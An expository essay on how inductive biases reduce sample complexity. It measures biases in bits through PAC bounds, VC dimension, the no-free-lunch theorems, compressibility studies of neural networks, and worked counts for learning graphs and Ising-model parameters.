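# How built-in inductive biases reduce the data needed to learn structure

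## What is an inductive bias, and how can it be counted in bits?

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some answers to others before it sees the data, or among those that fit the data equally well. A program that can only fit straight lines to points on a graph has an inductive bias, and so does one that can fit any curve but tries smoother ones first. The term goes back to Tom Mitchell, who argued in a 1980 Rutgers University report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that no program can learn without one. The examples a learner has seen never determine the answers for cases it hasn't seen, so it needs some other basis for choosing them. The no-free-lunch theorems later formalized this point.

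A well-chosen inductive bias reduces the data needed to learn by ruling out possibilities before the first example arrives. If we know that the answer is a straight line, two exact measurements are enough to find it, but if we know only that it is some sort of curve, we could take thousands and still be unsure what happens in the gaps. Less obvious knowledge about form, such as how many dimensions the data have or which points on a grid are neighbours, also shortens the list of possibilities. We can measure in bits how much shorter the list gets, and then convert the bits into a number of examples.

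### Halving the possibilities

Course slides from the University of Liège introduce the bit with a game called sixty-three. One player thinks of a whole number from 0 to 63 and the other asks yes/no questions. Asking whether the number is 32 or more is a good start, since either answer leaves 32 candidates. The next question leaves 16, and after six questions only one number remains. If it is 42, the answers are yes, no, yes, no, yes, no. Written as ones and zeros, they give 101010, which is 42 in binary. Each answer carries one bit, the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Picking out one of N possibilities takes log₂N bits, so twenty questions are enough to pick out one of just over a million.

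Learning a rule from examples is a similar game. A hypothesis is one candidate rule, and the hypothesis space, H, is the set of all hypotheses the learner could give as its answer. An example is an input with its correct label, and it rules out every hypothesis that gets the label wrong. The learner usually can't choose its questions, because examples come at random. A random example may rule out half of the remaining hypotheses or none of them, so the learner generally needs more than one example to gain one bit. Finding out how many more takes a short proof.

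The setting for the proof comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts it among the works that gave rise to the mathematical study of what efficient programs can learn. In Valiant's model, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a hypothesis whose error is at most ε, where error is the probability of mislabeling a new random input. This is why the model is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. A learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given error with a given confidence.

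In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved a limit on that number in one paragraph, crediting the result in part to their earlier paper *Occam's razor* (1987). The proof assumes that the true rule is in H and that the learner may return any hypothesis that agrees with all m of its examples. A hypothesis is bad if its error is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it labels m independent examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

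That takes care of a single bad hypothesis. For all of them together the proof uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If |H| is the number of hypotheses in the space, there are at most |H| bad ones, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this at or below δ and solving for m gives

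m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, any hypothesis the learner returns has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as the training and test examples come from the same one.

The number of examples needed depends on the number of hypotheses, |H|, only through its logarithm, which can be counted in bits because ln|H| is 0.693 times log₂|H|. Each bit of uncertainty adds 0.693/ε examples, which is about 7 at an error of 10% and about 69 at 1%. Roughly, this is because at 10% every example cuts the expected number of surviving bad hypotheses by at least a tenth, and it takes six or seven such cuts to halve it. Halving δ to gain confidence takes exactly as many extra examples as one more bit.

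### Ten yes/no attributes

Suppose a learner must tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones by ten yes/no attributes, such as whether the mushroom has a ring or white spores. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions of a mushroom. If the learner assumes nothing, its hypothesis space contains every Boolean function of these attributes, meaning every way of labeling the 1,024 descriptions "poisonous" or "edible". There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, so specifying one takes 1,024 bits.

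Now suppose the learner knows that the rule is a conjunction, a list of requirements that must all hold, such as "has a ring and does not have white spores". The rule can require, forbid or ignore each attribute, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, or about 16 bits. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 140 examples for conjunctions and about 7,100 for all functions. Knowing the form of the rule therefore removes about 1,008 bits of uncertainty and reduces the number of examples by nearly 7,000.

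The larger figure exceeds the 1,024 different inputs that exist, partly because random draws repeat, so seeing nearly every input takes many more than 1,024 draws. The proof also overestimates how many draws are needed. If all the inputs are equally likely, roughly 2,500 draws are enough to cover nine tenths of them with 95% confidence, and a learner that simply memorised those would already meet the target. The gap between the figures for conjunctions and for all functions becomes enormous with more attributes. For thirty attributes, with an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives 752 examples for conjunctions and 14,885,222,452 for all functions.

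The formula depends on how many hypotheses there are, not on what they look like. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes this point about the 1987 *Occam's razor* paper, whose title suggests a proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be right. A space of a few very complicated hypotheses gets the same guarantee as a space of equally few simple ones. For example, suppose a learner knows only that a function of seven attributes is positive on exactly 32 of the 128 inputs. That removes about 28 of the 128 bits, although most of the remaining functions are as irregular as before. Simplicity is useful mainly because there are few simple rules, so limiting complexity is a convenient way to get a small set of hypotheses.

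### Hard and soft bias

Allowing only conjunctions is a hard bias, which means it excludes some hypotheses entirely. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned that if a programmer fixes the language in which a learner states its concepts, and that language is unsuitable, the right concept may be impossible to describe and so impossible to learn. For example, if the poisonous mushrooms are those with a ring or white spores but not both, no conjunction describes them, and no number of examples will help. The proof above doesn't apply in this case because it assumes that the true rule is in H.

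A soft bias only makes some hypotheses less probable than others. It is usually written as a prior, which assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h) before the data arrive. A soft bias can also be measured in bits. According to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, an answer with probability p is like one of 1/p equally likely answers, so it takes log₂(1/p) bits to pick out. A hypothesis with prior 1/8 therefore takes three bits, whatever other hypotheses are in the space.

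Changing the proof to match takes one step. Instead of giving every bad hypothesis the same share of the permitted failure probability δ, give hypothesis h the share δ·p(h). The priors sum to at most one, so the total chance of failure is still at most δ. The condition becomes

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)),

where h is the hypothesis that the learner returns. If every hypothesis has the same prior, 1/|H|, this is the earlier formula again. A hard bias is the case in which some priors are zero, and a hypothesis with prior zero costs infinitely many bits.

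For the mushrooms, a cautious designer might put half of the prior on the conjunctions, spread evenly, and spread the other half over all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. A conjunction now costs one bit more than it did under the hard bias, and the formula gives 147 examples where it gave 140. Every other function stays within reach at about 7,135 examples, again only one bit's worth more than before. Seven examples is a small premium for insurance against being wrong about the form. (The learner does have to hold up its end, and return a conjunction whenever one fits.)

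What happens if the prior is badly wrong? The guarantee stays true and becomes less useful. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stressed that the result needs no relation at all between the prior and the source of the data. If a hypothesis with a high prior happens to fit, the learner has a strong guarantee, and if only improbable ones fit, a weak one. McAllester's version also allows for hypotheses that get some of the training examples wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the space satisfies

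true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

This version needs more examples because of the square root. Reducing the extra term to 0.1 for one of 59,049 equally probable conjunctions takes about 700 examples, five times as many as when the learner can assume a perfect fit.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that designers should nearly always choose a soft bias over a hard one. Wilson compared three ways of fitting a polynomial, a curve that can bend more times as its order increases: a 2nd-order polynomial (a hard bias), an unrestricted 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rises with the order of each term (a soft bias). The penalty makes the fit use the higher terms only when the data require them. The test covered three target functions of different complexity and a range of training-set sizes,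 with 100 fits of each. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two throughout. This is good evidence that a soft bias can guide learning with very little loss of accuracy, though it comes from one-dimensional curves and a penalty that suits them.

### When there are too many hypotheses to count

Counting hypotheses doesn't work when the space is infinite, as it is for intervals on a line, whose ends can fall anywhere. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, replaces the count. It is the size of the largest set of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension is 4 for rectangles in the plane with sides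 parallel to the axes, and n + 1 for straight boundaries that divide n-dimensional space in two.

In a sense, the VC dimension is still measured in bits. Labelling d points in every possible way takes 2^d different hypotheses, so the VC dimension of a finite hypothesis space H is at most log₂|H|, and it can be much smaller. Blumer and colleagues considered rules that give each of n yes/no attributes a weight and answer "yes" when the total passes a threshold. There are between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 2^(n²) such rules. For ten attributes, log₂|H| is therefore between 45 and 100 bits, but the VC dimension is at most 11. Many of the rules differ so little that telling them apart hardly matters for prediction, but log₂|H| still counts them as separate hypotheses.

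Blumer and colleagues proved that a hypothesis space is learnable in Valiant's sense, whatever the distribution of inputs, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. In that case, any learner that fits its data needs at most the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε) examples. This bound again grows in proportion to a number of bits, although its constants are far from tight.

David Haussler used the VC dimension to measure bias in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986). He defined a learner's "numerical bias" as the VC dimension of its effective hypothesis space, which is the set of hypotheses the learner could return given the kind of target and the number of examples. A lower number means a stronger bias. The journal article *Quantifying Inductive Bias* followed in 1988.

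Haussler applied the measure to learners of conjunctions. A naive learner returns the most specific conjunction that fits, which includes every requirement that all the positive examples share. Its effective space is the set of all conjunctions, whose VC dimension is at most 2n for n attributes, and the number of examples in its guarantee grows at least linearly with n. Another learner returns the fitting conjunction with the fewest terms. If the true rule has p terms, this learner never returns a longer one, and the VC dimension of its effective space is at most 4p·log₂(4p√n). The number of examples in its guarantee therefore grows only logarithmically with n, up to a smaller factor.

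Haussler's attributes could take many values, even real numbers, so he needed the VC dimension. With yes/no attributes, the simpler method of counting hypotheses shows the same effect. The table uses the finite-class formula with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Attributes | Any conjunction | Conjunction of at most three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 bits, 140 examples | 10 bits, 101 examples |
| 100 | 158 bits, 1,129 examples | 20 bits, 171 examples |
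| 1,000 | 1,585 bits, 11,016 examples | 30 bits, 240 examples |

Specifying an unrestricted conjunction requires a three-way choice for every attribute, at log₂3 bits each. Specifying a short one requires only identifying the relevant attributes, which takes log₂n bits each if there are n to choose from. So a learner restricted to short rules can consider hundreds of irrelevant attributes without needing much more data.

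Haussler showed that finding the shortest conjunction that fits a sample is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in general unless many other problems that look hard also have fast solutions. A fast alternative is to repeatedly add whichever term rules out the most remaining negative examples. For m negative examples, this method needs at most about p·ln m terms, and its guarantee is only slightly weaker than that of the ideal learner.

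A larger hypothesis space is sometimes easier to search. Haussler's later survey, *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*, gives the example of threshold rules whose weights must all be 0 or 1. On standard assumptions, no efficient learner can find a good rule of that form. An efficient learner can find a good rule if it may use arbitrary weights, but it needs more examples.

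### How far the bound lies above the real need

All these figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed. A learner may need far fewer, because the formulas must hold for the worst target, the worst distribution of inputs and the worst choice among the hypotheses that fit the examples. In the same survey, Haussler called the bounds "likely to be overly pessimistic in practice" and advised against using the basic theory to predict learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples.

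The general VC formula can greatly overestimate how many examples are enough. Blumer and colleagues imagined learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights, when the true rule is a rectangle on the height-weight plane. Suppose the learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all its positive examples. This rectangle can be wrong only near the four edges of the true one, so it is enough for one example to land in each of four strips along those edges, where each strip has probability ε/4. The union bound over the four strips gives (4/ε)ln(4/δ), or about 175 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The general VC formula gives about 2,250 for the same problem.

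Because the upper limits are this loose, their ratio is a poor measure of how much data a bias saves. In the ten-attribute example the ratio was about fifty to one, and some of that could be slack. A firmer comparison needs a lower limit, a number of examples below which every learner fails on some target. Fano's inequality gives lower limits of this kind from bits, and Blumer and colleagues proved one from the VC dimension. Their argument is that any guess about an unseen input is wrong for half of the functions that fit the examples seen so far. For all Boolean functions of ten attributes, the VC dimension is 1,024, and the lower limit at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is 727 examples. A learner that knows the rule is a conjunction needs at most 140. The saving is therefore at least fivefold when all inputs are equally likely, even if the upper limits are loose.

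## Why can no learner do without a bias?

The lower limit of 727 examples for the mushroom problem relies on an even split among the functions that fit the examples, with half giving each label to any unseen input. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, drew from the same split the much broader conclusion that no learner predicts unseen inputs better than a coin toss when results are averaged over every possible target. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

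### The theorem and a small proof

Suppose there are N possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, so that there are 2^N possible target functions. A learner A is any fixed rule that turns a training set into a prediction for every input. Choose which inputs the training set contains, leaving at least one out, and let err(A, f) be the share of the left-out inputs that A gets wrong when f supplies the labels. Then for every learner

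(1/2^N) Σ err(A, f) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over all 2^N functions. Since this is true for each choice of training inputs, it is true however we draw them. Wolpert's version also covers noisy labels. There, each input has its own probability of getting the label 1, and the average gives equal weight to every value of that probability.

A small case shows why the theorem is true. If mushrooms have only three yes/no attributes, there are eight possible descriptions and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A learner that sees six of the eight with their labels is left with four labellings that fit, one for each way of labelling the last two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one of the four labellings, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last, so its average error on them is ½. The same is true for each of the 64 ways of labelling the six training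 examples, so the average over all 256 labellings is also ½. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a case of this size with bowls of oatmeal instead of mushrooms.

The general proof pairs each function with the one that differs from it only at an unseen input x. Both functions produce the same training set, so the learner makes the same prediction at x for both and is right for exactly one of them.

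The learner starts with eight bits of uncertainty, and each new example removes exactly one. After six examples, two bits remain, one for each mushroom it hasn't seen, so the examples provide no information about those two. A bias changes this by linking the inputs to one another. Suppose the learner knows that some conjunction describes the poisonous mushrooms. There are 27 conjunctions of three attributes, and a single poisonous mushroom with all three attributes rules out all but eight. Seven of those eight classify a mushroom with none of the attributes as edible, so one example has shifted the odds for a mushroom the learner has never seen.

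The theorem scores learners only on unseen inputs, because a learner that memorises its examples gets the seen ones right. It also treats every prediction as either right or wrong. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that learners do differ on average under other measures, such as squared error. For instance, always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the target is 0 or 1, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average.

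The theorem applies to any procedure, however sensible it looks. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the training data and picks the method that makes the fewest errors on it, while anti-cross-validation picks the method that makes the most. Both are fixed rules from data to predictions, so both have an average error of ½. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares cross-validation to the scientific method and remarks that nobody disputes the assumption behind it, although it is hard to express as a prior.

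### The worst-case version

A second version of the theorem, from learning theory, doesn't average over targets. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David consider a learner whose training set is at most half as large as the set of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a target and an input distribution for which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked version of the result in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

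For a learner given m training examples, the proof takes 2m equally likely inputs and creates a random target by labeling them with coin flips. At least half of the inputs never appear in the training set, so a newly drawn input is unseen with probability at least ½, and the learner mislabels an unseen input with probability ½. Its error, averaged over all targets and training sets, is therefore at least ¼, so for at least one target the error averages ¼ or more over random training sets. Since the error can't exceed 1, for that target it must be above 1/8 at least one seventh of the time.

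Thirty yes/no attributes give over a billion possible inputs, so even with half a billion examples, an unbiased learner will still fail on some target. With infinitely many inputs, no number of examples is enough. This is one half of the earlier result that a hypothesis space is learnable only if its VC dimension is finite.

The averaged version implies that all learners are equally good, but only if all targets are weighted equally. The worst-case version needs no weighting and also counts errors on seen inputs, but it doesn't imply that learners are equal. It implies that each learner fails on some target that another learner would get right, even if that other learner is just the one that always answers with that target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot that show these two claims are distinct. In some problems of predicting endless sequences, every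 learner has a rival that succeeds wherever that learner does and in other cases too, so some learners are strictly better than others but none is best.

### A world of random labels

How much the averaged version matters in practice depends on its use of a uniform average. Drawing a target uniformly from all functions amounts to tossing a separate coin for every input, so almost every target is pure noise. Rao and colleagues replied early on, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, that this describes a universe where learning is impossible by definition. All learners therefore do equally badly there.

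The guarantees in the previous section still hold in such a universe, but they are useless there. Suppose coin flips label all 1,024 descriptions of a ten-attribute mushroom. Even the best of the 59,049 conjunctions then mislabels more than 42% of them on average, so a learner that is sure to find a conjunction nearly as good as the best one gains almost nothing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the theorem and the guarantees are compatible in this way in general. They also show that when there are many inputs, it matters little whether error is measured only on the unseen ones. With 40 yes/no attributes, all combinations equally likely, and a million examples, including the seen inputs changes the expected error by less than one part in a million.

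Wolpert uses the uniform average to compare learners, without claiming that the world is uniform. He says a learner's real performance depends on how well it matches the targets that actually occur. He adds that if we average over all possible priors on targets, every learner again comes out equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that a uniform weighting of priors needs as much defence as a uniform weighting of targets, and I see no answer to that in the mathematics.

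Wolpert is still right, though, that knowing the world isn't uniform doesn't tell us which learner to use. For that, we need to know which targets are more common than others.

### Compressible data

One proposal is that simple targets, meaning those with short descriptions, are more common. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. Few strings have short programs, because there are few short programs. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible ways to fill in the table of 1,024 mushroom labels can be shortened by 20 bits. A table that follows a conjunction takes only about 16 bits, plus a fixed program that expands a conjunction into a table. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity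 in general, but any successful compression gives an upper limit on it.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used compression to test whether real labels look random. If a trained classifier gives the correct label a probability p, recording that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a good classifier can record the labels in few bits. They also counted the bits needed to store the classifier and the decoding program. They tested plain neural networks on tables of data from many fields, and image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the total was far below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, which would almost never happen with random labels.

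This shows that the uniform average does not describe these datasets. People collect labels mostly when they expect to be able to predict them, so the datasets are not a random sample of all problems, but they do represent the kind of problem that people want learners to solve.

Showing that a single bias suits many such problems is harder. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, and converted each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained small convolutional networks on the images. These networks apply the same local filters across the whole image, which makes little sense when neighbouring pixels represent unrelated columns, but they still predicted well. An error bound of the kind in the previous section, with a prior that halves for each extra bit in a hypothesis's compressed length, came close to their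 test error. A preference for short descriptions could therefore account for most of their success.

Another experiment tested language models for the same bias towards simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, so a second test used an untrained GPT-2, with random weights. It also produced simple sequences of ten tokens exponentially more often than complex ones. In this second test, simplicity meant only that a short pattern repeats, a much narrower idea than having a short program.

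Wolpert had objected that earlier appeals to Kolmogorov complexity just assume a prior in favour of simple targets. The measurements by Goldblum and colleagues provide some evidence for that prior. But the measurements can't prove that the next dataset will be compressible too, because inferring that from past datasets also means generalizing from seen cases to unseen ones.

### Guarantees that take the bias as given

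That last difficulty is David Hume's problem of induction, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning theory doesn't have to solve it. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a rule that takes only data as input. Many standard methods also take a set of hypotheses F that the user supplies. We can then ask whether such a method makes good use of F, whatever F is.

A method that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors from a finite set F has an expected error within √(ln|F|/2n) of the best in F, given n examples from any distribution of inputs and labels. A method that picks the hypothesis with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst in F. This is a good reason to prefer the first method, and a similar argument favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation.

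None of this justifies F. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a set of hypotheses, but that no set of hypotheses has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain why this is less alarming than it sounds. Every inference needs some assumption, but inferences need not all share the same one, such as that nature is uniform. A botanist can use facts about mushrooms to defend the use of conjunctions for them. Those facts rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, so the problem of induction remains, but it is no worse for machine learning than for any other inquiry.

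This account describes neural networks less well. A large network can represent almost any function, so we can learn little about its bias from F. The bias comes from the architecture and training procedure, which together favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Researchers have to find out by experiment which functions these are.

### Does one simplicity bias suit every task?

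Two 2026 studies of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, suggest that the biases of current networks are broad but far from universal. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether small changes to the design would suit particular tasks better. A transformer passes its internal numbers through fixed curves, whose shape affects which functions it learns easily. They replaced these with adjustable curves and tuned them for one task on held-out data. They then froze the curves and retrained the network from scratch on either the same task or a different one.

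On eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers or copying a sequence, the tuned designs did much better than the standard transformer. For example, they learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. The gains rarely carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with the digits written forwards and backwards, and many tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for. On a set of children's stories, tuning improved next-token accuracy at eleven of twelve model sizes, usually by less than one percentage point. Unlike the designs tuned on algorithmic tasks, those tuned on one text or code dataset worked about as well on the others.

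Teney and colleagues describe their results as in line with the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't predict them. It guarantees only that any learner fails on some possible functions, and those could all have been noise that nobody wants to learn. Teney and colleagues found by experiment that simple arithmetic and ordinary prose call for different biases. They used very small models, and they accept that the differences may vanish with more data.

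Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain multilayer networks on k-parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. For d = 16, both kinds of network labelled new inputs perfectly after training on 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. If the true rule had instead been picked at random from all the functions that fit those examples, they would have got half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

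The networks' bias was still weak compared with knowing the form of the rule. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of sixteen, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits. Any wrong choice mislabels half of all inputs, so each example halves the expected number of wrong choices that still fit the data. A learner that knew the form would need about 18 examples for 95% confidence, while the networks used thousands.

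On longer strings (d = 22), the multilayer network learned the rule reliably from 80,000 examples, while the transformer reached only 70% accuracy with 240,000 examples and thirty times as many training steps. When Paren added random errors to the training labels, the transformer was less sensitive to them, while the multilayer network often memorised them. Paren attributes both results to the transformer's stronger simplicity bias. The comparison doesn't isolate that bias, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and used dropout and weight decay, which discourage memorising.

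The parity result also complicates the case for Kolmogorov complexity. A parity rule on 22 bits assigns over four million labels, yet about 20 bits and a short program describe it completely, so its Kolmogorov complexity is extremely low. The transformer still struggled to learn it, which shows that a rule with a short program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to learn. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge such gaps, noting that a transformer does limited computation on each input, so there are many short algorithms it can't carry out.

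### What kind of bias is enough?

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that to learn anything, a learner must prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. The theorem doesn't specify where this preference comes from or how strict it is.

The choice of a suitable method for each problem can be automated, though people often take the theorem to mean that an expert must make it by hand. Goldblum and colleagues calculated how closely an automatically chosen model's error on held-back examples would match its true error. Picking one of 100 million candidate models takes about 27 bits. With 20,000 held-back examples, they put the gap between the two errors below 3.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The square-root formula from the previous section gives 2.4. The bias remains under automation, since someone still has to draw up the list of candidates and one of them has to be good.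 *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the general point that any procedure for judging whether a framework is adequate involves choices that also need defending.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about doing without experts. In *Exactness at Inference*, they argue that the known remedies for networks that fail outside the range of their training data, such as built-in symmetries, work only because a person supplied the right structure. This claim is about current architectures, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that it will hold for future ones.

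The bias can also be soft, favoring some functions without ruling out the others. The cautious mushroom designer in the previous section kept all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions available and needed only seven extra examples when the rule was a conjunction. Goldblum and colleagues tried something similar with two image networks. GoogLeNet, the smaller one, does better on the CIFAR photographs, and a larger vision transformer does better on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. They blended the networks' outputs, with a penalty that grew as the blend relied more on the transformer. The combination did well on both the small and the large datasets, so nobody had to choose between the networks in advance based on the amount of data.

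## How many bits does it take to identify a network of connections, and how many if its form is given?

The mushroom rules sort single items into two classes, but we often want to learn which parts of a system affect which others, such as which genes regulate each other, which neurons fire together, or which politicians vote alike. We can draw such a system as a graph, with a node for each part and a link between any two parts that interact directly. We can count the possible graphs, as we can with rules, to find how many bits each piece of knowledge about a graph's form saves.

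### Counting graphs on 64 nodes

A network of 64 labelled nodes has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs of nodes, and each pair is either linked or not. There are therefore 2²⁰¹⁶ possible networks, and identifying one takes 2,016 bits, or one yes/no answer per pair.

Suppose the learner knows that there are exactly 128 links but not where they are. Naming one pair takes about 11 bits, so a list of 128 pairs takes about 1,405. But 716 of those bits describe the order of the list, which doesn't matter, and a few more are unnecessary because no pair can appear twice. That leaves 683 bits.

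If every node has exactly four neighbours, there are still 128 links, but they can no longer be concentrated on a few nodes. To count these graphs, we give each node four loose ends and join the 256 ends in pairs, which we can do in 256!/(128! × 2¹²⁸) ways. The four ends of a node are interchangeable, so we divide by 24 for each of the 64 nodes. Only about one joining in 43 avoids linking a node to itself or linking the same two nodes more than once, so we also divide by 43. Identifying one of the graphs that remain takes about 541 bits.

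Now suppose the learner knows the graph's form, an 8-by-8 grid whose opposite edges are joined so that every node has four neighbours, but not which node sits where. There are 64! ways to place the nodes, so specifying one placement takes 296 bits. But we can slide the whole pattern to any of 64 positions, and rotate or reflect it in eight ways, without changing the links. Each graph therefore corresponds to 512 placements, so identifying the graph takes 9 fewer bits, or 287. If the learner also knows the positions, only one graph is possible and no bits are needed.

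The table adds the same calculation for a 32-by-32 grid.

| What the learner knows | Bits, 64 nodes | Bits, 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,016 | 523,776 |
| The number of links (two per node) | 683 | 19,323 |
| Every node has exactly four neighbours | 541 | 16,921 |
| The graph is a square grid with joined edges | 287 | 8,756 |
| The same, and which node sits where | 0 | 0 |

The biggest saving comes from the least specific fact, that links are few. For p nodes, the first row grows as p², while the next three all grow roughly as p·log p. Knowing that the graph is a grid halves the cost compared with knowing only that every node has four neighbours, and it goes on roughly halving it however large the graph gets. The word "grid" is worth much more to a learner that also knows the positions. (A learner that knows only that the form is one of eight pays up to three bits more to settle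 which.)

A fixed grid is a hard bias, and a real system may have a few links that don't belong to it. Allowing for them takes few extra bits. The known grid leaves 1,888 pairs unlinked, so locating three extra links among them takes about 30 bits, plus a few to specify how many there are. The learner keeps nearly all of the saving and can still describe a grid with shortcuts.

### Counting link strengths

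Links also have strengths, and to count those we need a model of how linked nodes behave. The standard one for two-valued variables is the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each node s has a value x_s of +1 or −1, and the probability of a whole pattern of values is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ h_s x_s + Σ θ_st x_s x_t).

The first sum runs over nodes and the second over links. The number h_s makes node s lean towards +1 or −1. A positive strength θ_st makes two linked nodes tend to agree, and a negative one makes them tend to disagree. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions* (Santhanam and Wainwright, 2009) describes one application to politicians' votes on a bill, where a positive strength means that two politicians tend to vote together even once we know how everyone else voted.

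If any pair of nodes can interact, 64 nodes have 64 leanings and 2,016 strengths, or 2,080 parameters. If the learner knows the grid, all but 128 of the strengths are zero, which leaves 192 parameters. If the grid also looks the same everywhere, only three parameters remain: one leaning for all nodes, one strength for all horizontal links and one strength for all vertical links.

This follows an argument in Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017). Their example is a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. If the logarithm of the probability is a quadratic polynomial in the pressures, it has (n+1)(n+2)/2 coefficients. If each moment interacts directly only with the next (locality), they count 2n. If the interaction is also the same at all times (symmetry), they count 3. The figure of 2n leaves out the n linear terms, which vanish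 if we measure each pressure from its average. Locality and symmetry are common in physics, and they argue that this helps explain how neural networks of practical size can model so much of the world. A convolutional network also repeats one set of parameters across a grid.

Restricting interactions to pairs is itself a strong bias. Lin and colleagues note that an arbitrary probability distribution over n two-valued variables needs about 2ⁿ coefficients, because any group of variables may interact jointly. For 64 nodes that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the restriction to pairs removes far more coefficients than the step from 2,080 to 3. Whether pairs are enough depends on the system. *Inverse statistical problems* (Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg, 2017) reviews a study of 40 neurons in a salamander's retina that recorded which of them fired in each 20-millisecond interval. Forty neurons have about a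 trillion possible firing patterns, far too many to tabulate from any recording. A pairwise model has only 820 parameters, and later tests on groups of three neurons found that it matched the data well. With around 100 neurons, the pairwise model begins to fail, and researchers have added interactions among three or more.

### What a parameter costs

A connection's strength is a real number, so specifying it exactly would take infinitely many bits, but the data determine it only to limited precision. With N samples, the uncertainty in a parameter shrinks as 1/√N, so if the parameter could lie anywhere in a range of about 1, the data can distinguish about √N values. Picking one out takes log₂√N = ½ log₂N bits. *Thinking about the brain* explains this number of bits in terms of the factor by which the data shrink the space of possible parameters.

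For N = 10,000, half of log₂N is 6.64 bits. The unrestricted model then requires about 13,800 bits, the known grid about 1,280, and the grid that looks the same everywhere about 20.

The last figure is somewhat low because when 64 links share a strength, each sample provides 64 observations of it, so the data determine it more precisely. If those observations were independent, each of the three parameters would need three more bits, for a total of about 29.

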